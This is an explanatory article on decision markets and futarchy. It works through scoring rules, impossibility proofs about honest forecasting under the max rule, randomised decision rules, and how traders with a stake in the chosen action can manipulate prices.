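# Decision markets and futarchy when traders have stakes in the chosen action

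## How a market can choose a policy

A decision market is a way of choosing between actions by betting on their results. The decision maker opens a market for each action, where traders bet on what will happen if that action is taken, and then takes the action with the best price. Bets on the other actions are refunded. Futarchy is a proposal to govern a country this way. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a policy would become law once the betting clearly favoured it as a way to raise that measure. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, came up with both ideas.

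The case for decision markets rests on the good forecasting record of betting markets, which comes mostly from markets on things like elections, races and sales figures. In those markets, moving the price usually affects a trader only through the profit or loss on the bet. But in a decision market, the price determines which policy is chosen, and some traders will care a great deal about that choice. Whether such prices deserve trust therefore depends on traders' incentives, and so on exactly how they are paid.

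### Prices as probabilities

A basic prediction market contract pays a fixed sum, say $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise. The event can be almost anything that a third party can check afterwards. For example, an offshore exchange listed a contract paying $100 if Admiral John Poindexter of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lost his post by a set date (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, *Prediction Markets*, 2004).

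*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2007) starts its explanation of the price with a bank. The bank can sell the pair "pays $1 if the Democrats win" and "pays $1 if they do not" for $1 without risk, because exactly one of the two will pay. Suppose the first contract trades at 70 cents. A trader who thinks the chance of a win is 80% expects to make ten cents on each contract she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to make ten cents on each contract he sells. The price settles when nobody with money left to bet sees enough profit in moving it further, so a price of 70 cents is a rough consensus that the chance is 70%.

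Reading a market price as a probability is only roughly right. As Hanson notes, it ignores the possibility that a dollar is worth more to traders in one outcome than in the other, and betting markets with high transaction costs are known to misprice long shots. Still, betting markets did respectably in the comparisons he collects. They came closer than major national polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and they beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales in 6 of 8 cases, though that sample is tiny.

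### Paying for a forecast

Ordinary betting needs someone to take the other side of the bet, which is a problem when only one person has relevant information. If everyone else knows they lack it, they will refuse to trade with her, and the price will not reflect what she knows.

A scoring rule gets round this by doing without the other side. A sponsor asks a forecaster for probabilities and pays her by a formula once the outcome is public. The rule is proper if she expects the most money from reporting what she really believes, and strictly proper if any other report earns her less on average. The best-known one is the quadratic rule, which Brier introduced in 1950. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, writes it as

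sᵢ = aᵢ + b(2rᵢ − Σₖ rₖ²)

Here i is the outcome that occurred, rᵢ is the probability she gave it, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The constant aᵢ is a fixed payment, and b sets the size of the stakes.

A numerical example shows why a forecaster can expect to earn more by reporting honestly. In this example, a is zero, b is $1, and the forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening.

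| Her report | Payment if it happens | Payment if it does not | What she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 70% | $0.82 | $0.02 | $0.58 |
| 90% | $0.98 | −$0.62 | $0.50 |

Shading the report in either direction costs her eight cents on average. In general, with two outcomes, a report that differs from her belief by d costs her an average of 2bd². That loss is zero only when d is zero, so the rule is strictly proper. This reasoning holds as long as she cares about average winnings rather than risk, and nothing else she values depends on the number she reports.

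Scoring rules have another problem when there are several forecasters, who give different answers that the sponsor has no good way of combining. Hanson's market scoring rule solves this by keeping a single public forecast that anyone may change at any time. A trader who changes it receives the score of her new forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. She cannot alter the earlier forecast's score, so she maximises the difference by maximising her own score, which she still does by reporting what she believes.

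The sponsor opens the forecast at 50%, Ann moves it to 70%, and Bob moves it to 90%. Using the scores in the table, Ann collects 82 − 50 = 32 cents and Bob 98 − 82 = 16 cents if the event happens. If it does not, Ann owes 48 cents and Bob 64, and each has to deposit that much before trading. The intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added up, so the sponsor's total is the last score minus the first. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, points out that, in general, a thousand traders cost the sponsor no more than one trader who ends up at the same forecast. In this example the sponsor pays at most 50 cents.

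What makes this a market is that raising a probability amounts to buying contracts on the event. The scheme therefore works as an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it a little with each trade. In the version based on the logarithm of the reported probability, if the program has sold x contracts that pay when the event happens and y that pay when it does not, the price of the first kind is

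p = e^(x/b) / (e^(x/b) + e^(y/b))

If b is $100 and the opening price is 50 cents, fifty contracts cost $28.09 and buying them raises the price to about 62 cents. If the event happens, the buyer makes a profit of $21.91, the same amount the logarithmic score pays for moving a forecast from 50% to about 62%. The sponsor can lose at most $69.31, and in return gets a market where a lone expert can always trade.

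### Two markets and a deadline

Decision markets also need conditional bets, which hold only if a stated condition is met. Suppose a trader pays 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and the exchange will cancel the trade and refund her unless a particular candidate gets the nomination. When deciding what to pay, she only needs to consider scenarios in which that candidate is nominated, so the price is an estimate of the probability that the Democrats win given that nomination.

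A market can produce the same number without calling off any trades. Hanson's *Policy Markets* gives an example in which a bank splits $1 into four contracts, one for each combination of Clinton winning or losing re-election and the US going to war or staying out. If "Clinton and war" trades at 10 cents and the two contracts in which Clinton wins trade at 50 cents together, traders put the chance of war under Clinton at 10/50, or 20%. A similar division gives the chance of war without him, and a voter would want to know the difference between the two. One drawback is that N events allow roughly N² conditional bets, as Hanson's *Conditional Markets* points out. Ordinary traders will never trade that many actively, which is one reason an automated market maker is so useful here.

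Hanson's example is a fictional company, OldTek, that must decide whether to keep or dismiss its chief executive. In his version, people trade the company's shares, but the arithmetic is shorter with contracts that pay $1 if the share price is above $50 a year after the decision.

OldTek opens two markets on that same event. Trades in the "keep" market stand only if the chief executive stays, and trades in the "dismiss" market stand only if he goes. Each market has a quadratic market maker with b set to $10,000 and an opening price of 50 cents. Anyone may trade in either market until a deadline the company announces, such as the last day of the quarter. A junior employee who thinks the boss is ruining the firm can buy in the "dismiss" market and sell in the "keep" market. At the deadline, the price is 45 cents in the "keep" market and 60 cents in the "dismiss" market. Under the max rule,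 the company takes the action with the higher price, so it dismisses him. The exchange cancels every trade in the "keep" market and refunds the money. The "dismiss" market settles a year later, when each contract pays $1 if the shares are above $50 and nothing otherwise.

Nobody ever finds out whether 45 cents was a good estimate, because the chief executive did not stay, and nobody earns anything for having been right about it. Hanson considers the complaint that this is unfair to supporters of unpopular proposals, who keep betting on policies that are never tried. He replies that there is always some chance other traders will change their minds before the deadline, but concedes that with transaction costs this may not be enough of an incentive.

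The max rule is also cruder than anything Hanson recommends. He wants prices to differ "clearly" before anything changes. At OldTek, this could mean requiring the highest offer to buy in the "dismiss" market to exceed the lowest offer to sell in the "keep" market for 90% of the quarter's last week. But the max rule is the simplest decision rule, and it isolates the basic incentive problem.

### From advice to law

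The *Policy Markets* page is dated April 25, 1996, which Hanson gives as the day he first posted the idea. He writes in *My Best Idea* (2026) that it combined two older thoughts: that speculative markets are good at pooling information, and that information is valuable mainly when it bears on a specific decision. He adds that organisations willing to try it have been hard to find, and that trials have begun only in the last few years. The term "decision markets" goes back to a 1999 article of that name. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson credits that article with explaining how conditional prices could advise a decision. The first version of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the paper with the full scheme of government, followed in September 2000. Hanson says in the paper that he picked the name "futarchy" for no particular reason.

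The proposal became much more radical between 1999 and 2000. In *Decision Markets*, a talk to colleagues, Hanson (1999) proposed markets that would only advise. Traders would price the crime rate with and without gun control, for example. The public would come to defer to the prices, and politicians would then have to defer too, at least partly. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange, had already run something similar in 1996, when it let people bet on each party's share of the presidential vote depending on whom the Republicans nominated. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) uses those prices to show how such a market could have guided the party. By Hanson's reading, traders always expected some other Republican to do better than Bob Dole. The prices didn't bind the party, and it nominated Dole anyway.

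Futarchy removes that freedom. Hanson's short manifesto, *Futarchy*, gives the basic rule that a proposal becomes law when a betting market clearly estimates that it would increase expected national welfare. The contracts pay in proportion to measured welfare W instead of all or nothing, so their prices estimate an average, and the test is whether E[W | new policy] clearly exceeds E[W | status quo]. Voters choose what goes into W. Hanson's longer paper adds safeguards, such as a short window for approving each proposal and a veto if traders expect the policy to look bad under next year's definition of welfare. In one possible set of conservative rules, proposers pay a $100,000 fee and receive ten times that amount if the market approves.

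Whether an advisory or a binding market is safer depends on the risk. If a board knows things that traders do not, its choice reveals some of that information, and traders will price it into an advisory market. Hanson's remedies are to let the insiders trade or to let the price determine the choice. When traders have a stake in the chosen action, the advisory market seems safer to me.

A board that treats the market price only as advice can discount a price that looks suspicious, but if the price decides the policy, anyone who wants that policy badly enough will find it worthwhile to spend money moving the price.

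### When the bet changes the world

Trading a contract on whether it will rain on Monday doesn't affect whether it rains. The price only reflects what traders believe, and a trader who pushes it away from the truth loses money to whoever pushes it back. The proof that a forecaster does best by reporting honestly under a proper scoring rule relies on the same independence, because it assumes that her report changes how much she is paid but not which outcome occurs.

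In a decision market, a trader's report affects both her profit in each market and which action the company takes. Her expected profit is the chance that the company keeps the chief executive times her expected gain in the "keep" market, plus the chance that it dismisses him times her expected gain in the "dismiss" market. Those chances depend on the prices after she trades. Under the max rule, the chance of an action jumps from zero to one when its price overtakes the other. Three kinds of trader can exploit this, the first of whom wants only trading profit.

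In the OldTek example, "keep" is trading at 45 cents and "dismiss" at 60 just before the deadline. A consultant with no interest in who runs the firm discovers that the true chances are 60% and 65%. If she corrects both prices, the chief executive is dismissed, which is the better decision, and she expects to make $50 for raising the "dismiss" price by five cents. But the "keep" price is further off, so she can make more by correcting it to 60 cents and pushing "dismiss" down to 55. The chief executive then stays, and she expects to make $450. She loses no money on her false "dismiss" trade because the exchange cancels it. Later work developed this problem into impossibility proofs.

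The chief executive has a stake in the decision apart from any trading profit. Suppose that 45% is the true chance if he stays. He can save his job by pushing the "keep" price to 61 cents, at an expected trading loss of $512, which is a small sum for a chief executive. Hanson warns in his slides that "decision gains might outweigh trade losses". His answer is that other traders, knowing what the chief executive wants, will trade against him for profit and push the price back. OldTek's charter would help them by making him trade under his own name. How well this works depends on whether they have the time and money, and on how sure they are that he is bluffing rather than acting on good news about the company.

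A trader may also have power over the outcome or its measurement. For example, a finance director could buy "dismiss" contracts until that side wins, then a year later have the company spend its cash on its own shares in the week of settlement, so that the price closes above $50. Her contracts would pay in full. The forecast would be accurate, since the stated event happened, but worthless as advice about who should run the firm. In a 1999 talk, Hanson listed this kind of moral hazard among his cautions and asked whether it calls for limits on anonymous trading.

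## Proofs that honest forecasts cannot be guaranteed

The consultant at OldTek only wanted to profit from trading, and she still made the most money by steering the board to the worse choice. Othman and Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that this problem does not depend on OldTek's particular prices or market maker. Even when experts and traders are decision-agnostic, meaning that they have no stake in the decision beyond their trading profit, honesty is not always the most profitable policy.

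### A single expert

Suppose a company has to choose between two marketing campaigns, A and B. It hires an expert to estimate each campaign's chance of reaching a sales target, runs the campaign with the higher estimate (the "max rule"), and pays her by a scoring rule once the sales figures are in. Ideally the scoring rule would be strictly proper, so that misreporting either chance would lower her expected pay. Othman and Sandholm prove that no such scoring rule exists for the max rule or any other deterministic decision rule, meaning one in which the reported numbers alone determine the action.

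To prove this, suppose the company runs A whether an expert reports 60% for A and 30% for B, or 60% and 20%. An expert who believes the first forecast and one who believes the second agree about A, so each report has the same expected score for both. But a strictly proper score would have to give each expert a higher expected score for reporting her own belief than for reporting the other's, which is impossible.

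Pairs of reports like these are common under the max rule, and any other deterministic rule has them too. With three possible estimates for A and three for B, there are nine possible reports. If there were no such pair, the company could run A for at most one report at each of A's three estimates, and B for at most one report at each of B's three. That covers at most six reports, so the company would have no action to take on at least three.

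The company might not need a good estimate for the campaign it rejects, as long as the expert identifies the better campaign and gives an honest probability for that one. Othman and Sandholm call a scoring rule "quasi-strictly proper" if it leads the expert to do this. The best-known scoring rules do not meet even this weaker requirement.

Suppose the expert believes that A has a 50% chance and B a 25% chance. The logarithmic score pays her the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. With logarithms to base 10, if she is honest, the company runs A and she expects

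0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5 = −0.301

If she claims instead that A has only a 10% chance, the company runs B and she expects

0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 = −0.244

So she does better by talking the company out of its better campaign. (Both numbers are negative, but the company can add a fixed fee.)

The problem is that she is fairly sure B will fail, and the logarithmic score rewards confidence. The score is symmetric, so forecasting 80% for something that happens earns the same as forecasting 20% for something that doesn't. Under any symmetric, strictly proper score, an honest expert's expected score is lowest for an event with a 50% chance, and it is the same for a campaign with a 25% chance of success as for one with a 75% chance. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) shows that such a score can suit a decision maker who takes the action whose probability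 of success is farthest from 50%, but it is hard to think of a company that would want to choose that way.

Othman and Sandholm's solution is an asymmetric score. If the expert reports q for the campaign that the company runs, she receives 2q − q² if it succeeds and −q² if it fails. When the true chance is p, she expects

2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

This is largest when q equals p, where its value is p², which rises as p goes from 0 to 1. In the example, A is worth 0.25 to her and B is worth 0.0625. She therefore wants the company to run A, has every reason to be honest about its chance of success, and cannot make money from a failure.

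### The last trader

This solution fails in a market. A trader receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the forecast she replaced, so she cares about how far she moved the price of the chosen action toward the truth.

Othman and Sandholm illustrate this with a market in which campaign A has an 80% chance of success and campaign B has a 75% chance. A's price is correct at 80 cents, but B's is only 20 cents. A market maker sells contracts that pay $1 on success, and it raises the price by one cent for each hundredth of a contract that it sells. (This is the quadratic market maker from the OldTek example, with b set to 25 cents.) The last trader before the deadline knows the true chances. If she raises B's price to 75 cents, the company runs A, the exchange cancels her trade and she earns nothing. If she raises it to just over 80 cents, the company runs B. She pays about 30 cents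 for 0.6 of a contract, at an average price of 50 cents, and her expected payout is 0.6 × 75 = 45 cents. So she expects to make about 15 cents by getting the company to run the worse campaign.

Another trader with the same information who arrives before the deadline gains nothing by only selling B back down to 75 cents, because the company would then choose A and the exchange would cancel the sale. Chen and Kash add that the exaggeration is safe for the trader who began it, because she gets her money back if the company runs A. A later trader can still make a small profit by first pushing A's price below 75 cents, which costs him nothing as long as the company runs B, and then selling B down to 75 cents for an expected gain of $0.00125. This doesn't help the company, which still runs B unless yet another trader buys A back up in time.

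The main manipulation can also be to understate the better action's chance of success. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company deciding whether to invest in solar or wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert knows that the figure for wind is right but that solar's chance is only one third. If she reports this, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing for correcting the solar forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance at all, the company invests in solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 under the quadratic score for that correction.

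Othman and Sandholm prove that under the max rule, every scoring rule leaves some prices and beliefs at which the last trader profits by exaggerating the chances of a worse action. Suppose that action A's price is correct, action B's price is far too low, and B's true chance of success is only slightly below A's. A trader who pushes B's price just above A's profits on everything she buys below B's true chance, and overpays only for what she buys above it. As the two chances get closer together, the overpayment shrinks to nothing, while the profit does not.

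The theorem concerns the last trader, or one who behaves as if she were the last. Earlier traders do not know the final prices, so they do not know which bets will stand. Chen and Kash consider a trader who believes that the final prices will be right whatever she does. She takes the decision as given, so any ordinary strictly proper score makes her honest. They also note that a wrong price need not persist if traders disagree slightly about the true chances, since a trader who thinks they are 79% and 74% has a reason to move at least one price. But as the deadline approaches, traders have less reason to trust that the final prices will be right regardless of their own trades, and a market with a fixed deadline always has a last trader.

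A sponsor can reduce the incentive to exaggerate but cannot eliminate it. Othman and Sandholm look for pricing rules that make it as small as possible. Suppose that A's price is correct and B's starts at zero. With linear pricing, a trader can profit from pushing B's price past A's whenever B's true chance of success is more than half of A's. Now suppose that the number of contracts it takes to raise the price by a cent grows with the eighth power of the price. The trader then has to buy most of her contracts at high prices, where she is overpaying, so she can profit only if B's chance is more than nine tenths of A's. The company may still pick the wrong campaign, but not one that is much worse. However, this market maker pays almost nothing for information about actions with a low chance of success, because a handful of contracts is enough to move their prices.

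### Other contracts

Called-off bets cause much of this trouble, but replacing them with joint contracts, which the exchange never cancels, makes it even more attractive to swing the decision. One joint contract pays $1 if the company runs B and B succeeds, and another pays $1 if the company runs B and B fails. The ratio of their prices implies B's chance of success, as in Hanson's example about Clinton and the war. If everyone expects the company to run A, both contracts trade at around a cent. A trader who knows that B's chance is 75% gains nothing by correcting the implied chance to 75%, because the company then runs A and her contracts expire worthless. If she pushes it above 80% instead, the company runs B, and the success contracts she bought for a few cents are worth 75 cents each.

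Another option is a single contract that pays $1 on success, whatever the company does. Suppose OldTek opens only one market, on whether its shares will be above $50 in a year, and the price is 65 cents. An employee knows that the true chance is 45% if the chief executive stays and 65% if he goes. She would like to sell, but if the board takes her sale as a warning and dismisses him, the chance becomes 65% and she has sold a contract worth 65 cents for less than that. She can profit only if the board ignores her sale. If the board reacts to every sale, she does not trade, and the board never learns what she knows.

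### Paying more for unlikely actions

All of these problems arise because some actions have no chance of being tested. Chen and Kash found that adding randomness to the decision rule does not help by itself. In their example, the company runs each campaign with a probability proportional to its price, and pays a score that is strictly proper for a lone expert under that rule. The prices are 80 and 70 cents, and a trader arrives who agrees with both. She still does best by moving both to 75, which gains her 0.005. She has to pay out the score of the forecast she replaces, and that score is higher on average if the company runs A, so she wants to make A less likely. If the next trader has the same beliefs, he leaves both prices at 75, where they are useless for choosing between the campaigns.

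The same year, Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found a payment rule that does work. The decision maker commits to giving every action some chance, whatever the final prices are. If she takes action a, which had probability d(a), she pays each trader the usual market score for that action divided by d(a). A trader's expected payment is then

Σₐ d(a) × (1/d(a)) × (expected score for her forecast of a)

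and the probabilities cancel. What is left is the sum of her expected scores over all the actions, as if each had its own ordinary prediction market and the decision maker were going to test every one of them. A trader can change the decision, but she gains nothing by it on average. Chen and colleagues' 2014 article compares this to an overworked teaching assistant who grades only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that he rarely grades, unless he makes those questions count for more in proportion to how rarely he picks them.

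In the example with prices of 80 and 20 cents, suppose the company runs the campaign with the higher price 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. If the last trader honestly raises B to 75 cents, the company runs B only 1% of the time but then pays her 100 times the usual profit, so she expects to make $0.15125. If she raises B just past 80 cents, the company runs B 99% of the time and divides her profit by 0.99, so she expects to make $0.15. Exaggerating now costs her $0.00125, the amount she overpaid for the contracts she bought between 75 and 80 cents.

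Chen and colleagues also prove that no score can make a decision market strictly proper unless the decision rule has full support, meaning that it gives every action some chance of being chosen whatever the prices. The argument resembles the one for deterministic rules. If the final prices leave some action with no chance, two traders who disagree only about that action expect the same payment from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, but it cannot be honest for both because they disagree. A lone expert's own report sets the probabilities, so in that case a rule may give an action no chance after certain forecasts. But the 2014 article shows that arbitrarily close to any such forecast is another after which every action must have a chance, and it describes this narrow exception as of doubtful practical use.

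The proof covers one trade at a time. A trader who plans to come back later may still gain by misleading the others first and then profiting from their mistakes, as can happen in ordinary prediction markets. Chen and colleagues show that known results about how those markets pool information carry over to decision markets if traders can learn nothing about one action from what they know about the others. They leave open the more realistic case, where the same news is relevant to several actions. The proof also does not cover traders with a stake in the decision, such as OldTek's chief executive.

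### The cost of randomising

Keeping forecasts honest requires enormous payments when the company rarely tests the less favoured action. The table shows how much the last trader could win or lose by honestly raising the price of B from 20 to 75 cents.

| Chance of running B | Expected profit | Most she can lose | Most she can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.15 | $2.61 | $2.89 |
| 1% | $0.15 | $26.13 | $28.88 |
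| 0.1% | $0.15 | $261.25 | $288.75 |

Each time the company makes the random choice ten times rarer, both extremes grow tenfold. Chen and colleagues prove that the sponsor's worst-case loss has no upper limit if an action's probability can get arbitrarily close to zero. They therefore suggest using a budget to set minimum probabilities. For each action, the sponsor takes the most it could owe before any scaling up and divides that by its budget. The result is the smallest probability it can give that action without risking a loss above the budget. If these minimum probabilities add up to more than one, the budget is too small. Otherwise the sponsor gives any remaining probability to the best action. In the example, with a budget of $10, the company would have to run B at least 2.9% of the time.

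At 1%, the trader has to deposit $26.13 for an expected profit of 15 cents, and 99 times out of 100 she neither wins nor loses anything. The theory assumes that she is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about her average profit, but most people would refuse this bet or want much more than 15 cents to take it.

In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) design a version with less risk for traders. A trader can buy contracts in any of the markets, and purchases are never refunded. If the company takes an action that had probability d, each contract on the outcome that follows pays $1/d, and contracts on the other actions pay nothing. They prove that 1/d is the payment that gives a trader the same expected profit as the scoring version. In the example at 1%, our trader pays 26 cents for 0.55 of a contract on B and can lose no more than that. If the company runs B and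 it succeeds, she makes $54.74, nearly twice the most she could win before. The trader's risk is now small, but the sponsor's is larger. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes an insurance scheme that passes the sponsor's risk to a third party, who would have to be risk-neutral.

Going through with the random choice may be a bigger obstacle for the company than the money. Chen and colleagues imagine a manager who uses a decision market to choose between two developers, one with an 80% chance of finishing on time and the other with a 70% chance. Hiring the weaker developer 1% of the time lowers the overall chance of finishing on time by only a tenth of a percentage point. But when the draw picks the weaker developer, the manager has to turn down the better one after seeing the forecasts. "This is simply not credible behavior",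 they write, and they think that practical use of decision markets probably depends on finding something more believable. If traders suspect that the manager will ignore the draw, they have the same incentives to mislead as under the max rule.

Traders need not know the probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that every action will have some chance of being chosen and that the sponsor will adjust their payments for those probabilities. A computer program can stick to a random draw more easily than a manager can. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses these scores to train simulated agents, each with some of the relevant information, on a repeated choice between actions. But in a one-off decision, even a small chance of taking a disastrous action may be too much.

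### Honest advice without randomising

To keep the max rule, Chen and Kash suggest paying a trader for her own forecast alone, without subtracting the previous trader's score, using a score such as Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric one. In the example with true chances of 80% and 75%, the last trader then expects 0.64 if she is honest and 0.56 if she raises B's forecast above A's, so she has no reason to exaggerate. But she would also expect 0.64 for confirming prices that were already right, and the sponsor's bill grows with every trader. Chen and Kash propose making the offer only occasionally, such as to one random trader each hour or day.

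Another way is to ask a single expert only which action to take. The solar and wind company could offer her a percentage of its profit, which gives her a reason to recommend the action she believes is best, and the company can take that action every time. Chen and colleagues prove in the 2014 article that some scoring rule makes a recommendation honest if and only if a convex function can represent the decision maker's preferences. Anyone who maximises an expected value meets this condition, but someone who would rather toss a coin between two actions than take either of them does not.

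An honest forecast along with the recommendation would help the company plan. But Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* proves that when a decision maker always follows the recommendation, the expected value of the recommended action is the only thing about the results, besides the recommendation itself, that she can give the expert a strict incentive to report honestly. If she pays for accuracy about anything else, such as the spread of possible results or the chance of one particular result, the expert will start to favour actions that are easy to predict. Suppose the best action leads to any of ten results with equal probability, while a bad action is certain to lead to a known bad result. An expert paid by the quadratic score expects 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

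They also show that every scoring rule that avoids this problem amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project, at prices that rise as she buys more. If the nth share costs n dollars, an expert who expects each share to pay $6.50 will buy six, and the company learns that her estimate is between $6 and $7. Once she owns shares, she also wants the project to do well. Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric score is a sale of this kind. An expert who reports q receives 2q contracts that each pay $1 on success, and she pays q² dollars for them. Her report reveals her whole forecast only because a campaign has two possible results, so a contract's expected value in dollars equals the chance of success.

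With several experts, the same reasoning implies that none of them may profit if the project goes badly. Decision markets routinely break this rule, because traders with bad news normally profit from it by selling. The junior employee at OldTek who sold contracts in the "keep" market would make money if the chief executive stayed and the shares then did poorly, so selling gave him a reason to want his boss to stay.

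Oesterheld and Conitzer find that this makes it hard to pay experts for how much their information changes the decision. If two pieces of evidence lead an expert to expect the same value from the project, she must expect the same payment for either, even if one changes the decision and the other does not. But when one expert's evidence settles the choice for certain, the company can safely pay another expert for the accuracy of her forecast, because that forecast no longer affects the choice. Otherwise, they propose paying each expert according to how much the company would have been willing to pay for her information before learning what it was.

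## Models of traders who want a particular decision

A payment rule can make honest forecasting the most profitable way to trade, but some traders have more to gain from the decision than from trading. Suppose campaign A has an 80% chance of success, campaign B has a 75% chance, and the market prices match these chances. The last trader before the deadline owns the studio that would film campaign B, and she will earn V dollars in profit if the company runs it.

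### What it costs to swing a decision

Under the max rule, she can change the decision at no cost. She sells contracts on A until its price falls just below 75 cents. The company then runs B, and the exchange cancels her sales. OldTek's chief executive could likewise have saved his job at no cost by pushing the "dismiss" price below the "keep" price, as long as nobody pushed it back up. Pushing the "keep" price above the "dismiss" price had an expected cost of $512.

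Inverse-probability scoring, which scales up the payments for unlikely actions, makes her pay. On average she now loses money on a false price in either market, whichever campaign the company runs. Let L be the number of contracts that it takes to move a price from zero to a dollar, so that a larger L means a more liquid market. (L is four times the b of the quadratic score.) To close A's lead of g by raising B's price, she has to buy Lg contracts, and she pays on average g/2 more for each than it is worth. Her expected loss is

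Lg × g/2 = Lg²/2

When g is 0.05, this comes to 0.00125L, so the company needs an L of about 800V to deter her. However, she can halve the cost by raising B's price by 2.5 cents and lowering A's by the same amount. Each move then costs her L(g/2)²/2, for a total of Lg²/4, so the company needs an L of about 1,600V to deter her.

This is a rough calculation, not a published result. It assumes that she is risk-neutral, that the company almost always runs the campaign with the higher price, and that nobody trades after her.

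Making the market this liquid is expensive for the company. If she stands to make $10,000 from the filing, L has to be 16 million. Suppose both markets opened at 50 cents and well-informed traders raised the prices to 80 and 75 cents. Those traders would expect to earn a total of $1.22 million, all of it from the company. Running the wrong campaign lowers the chance of success by only 5 percentage points, so if a success is worth $1 million, the company would be spending $1.22 million to avoid an expected loss of $50,000.

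The trader's cost grows with the square of g, while the company's loss grows only in proportion to g, so larger mistakes cost her more relative to the company's loss. If A leads by 20 points, an L of 100V is enough to deter her. More generally, a trader with a stake of V can overturn any lead smaller than 2√(V/L), so the company has to make its market four times as liquid to halve the largest mistake she can cause.

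### Paying off a known stake

If the company knows who has a stake and how large it is, it can cancel the stake out directly. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who has to hold a ceremony either in the town park or in a rented banquet hall. He asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but she is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor rents it. Everyone will find out whether it rained wherever the mayor holds the ceremony, so the problem of untested actions does not arise and her stake is the only obstacle to honesty.

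Suppose the kickback is $100, the mayor rents the hall if the chance of rain is above 40%, and he pays her by the quadratic score with b set to $1,000. She believes the chance is 30%. Claiming that it is just over 40% lowers her expected score by $20 but gets her the $100, so she lies.

Boutilier proposes paying her the usual score minus whatever she gains from the decision. If the mayor rents the hall, he deducts $100, so the lie costs her $20 and gains her nothing. Boutilier proves that any payment that always makes honesty her best choice must equal a proper score minus her benefit from the decision. She does not need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, as long as she can check afterwards which decision he took and trusts him to make the right deduction.

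With the deduction, she may decline to forecast, either because she expects to lose money by it or because she expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway if she says nothing. If the mayor can't order her to forecast, the cheapest way to be sure that she takes part is to pay her $100 if he uses the park and nothing if he rents the hall. She then gets $100 either way, so adding even a small strictly proper score gives her a reason to be honest. Apart from the added score, buying out a stake like this costs no more than the stake, whereas deterring the studio owner took a subsidy of more than a hundred times the owner's stake.

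The mayor also needs to know the size of the kickback. If he knows only that it is between $80 and $100 and deducts $80, she can still gain up to $20 by lying. In general, Boutilier shows that if the decision maker knows each of the expert's benefits to within δ, she can gain at most 2δ from a lie, or at most δ if he always errs in the same direction, such as by assuming the lowest possible value. With the score in this example, shifting her forecast by more than ten percentage points costs her over $20, so she will lie only if she believes the chance of rain is between 30% and 40%. The mayor loses little when she lies, because the park and the hall are almost equally good near his threshold. A score therefore needs heavy penalties for errors only near the forecasts at which the decision changes.

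Asking people how large their stakes are does not solve the problem, because anyone who expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate. Boutilier mentions preliminary work with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that there is generally no way to get an expert to report both their forecast and their interests honestly if the decision maker then takes the best action.

The method also becomes expensive in a market with many traders, and an exchange with anonymous accounts could not use it. Normally each trader pays for the score of the forecast she replaces, so the sponsor pays only for the final forecast's score. But a trader who likes the decision the current forecast leads to may prefer to leave the forecast alone, even if she knows it is wrong. To get her to trade, the sponsor has to compensate her as well as everyone before her. Boutilier finds that the subsidy grows in proportion to the number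 of traders, even when they all have the same interests.

### When other traders know about the stake

Even without compensation, other traders may be able to work out what a trader with a stake knows. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues imagine that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs a market on whether flu will be widespread next season and buys vaccine according to the final price. A vaccine manufacturer, whose sales rise with the final price, trades once, and then a second trader trades once.

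In the paper, both traders have private evidence, but the argument is easier to follow if only the manufacturer does. Suppose its evidence is equally likely to be strong, which makes the chance of widespread flu 70%, or weak, which makes it 30%. The market maker uses the logarithmic score with b set to $1 million. The manufacturer's sales profit rises in proportion to the final price and is $500,000 higher at 70 cents than at 30 cents.

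The second trader cannot assume that the manufacturer's price is what it believes. If he did, a manufacturer with weak evidence would push the price to 70 cents, losing about $339,000 on its trades and gaining $500,000 in sales. But it would never go above about 77 cents, because its expected trading loss would then exceed the gain. A manufacturer with strong evidence can therefore prove it by pushing the price to 77 cents. This costs it only about $14,000, because 77 cents is close to the 70 cents it believes is right. The second trader concludes that the evidence is strong, moves the price back to 70 cents, and collects the $14,000. The final price is right even though the manufacturer wanted to mislead everyone and never reported what it believed.

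Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because traders with different evidence reveal it by acting differently. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that one exists exactly when a manufacturer with strong evidence would be willing to push the price at least as high as one with weak evidence would in order to be believed. This condition always holds when the two traders' evidence is independent. It can fail when a manufacturer with weak evidence has much more to gain from being believed than one with strong evidence, and then some information is always lost. Even when the condition holds, there may be other equilibria in which the manufacturer hides its evidence, so revealing it depends on the second trader interpreting a very high price as a sign of strong evidence.

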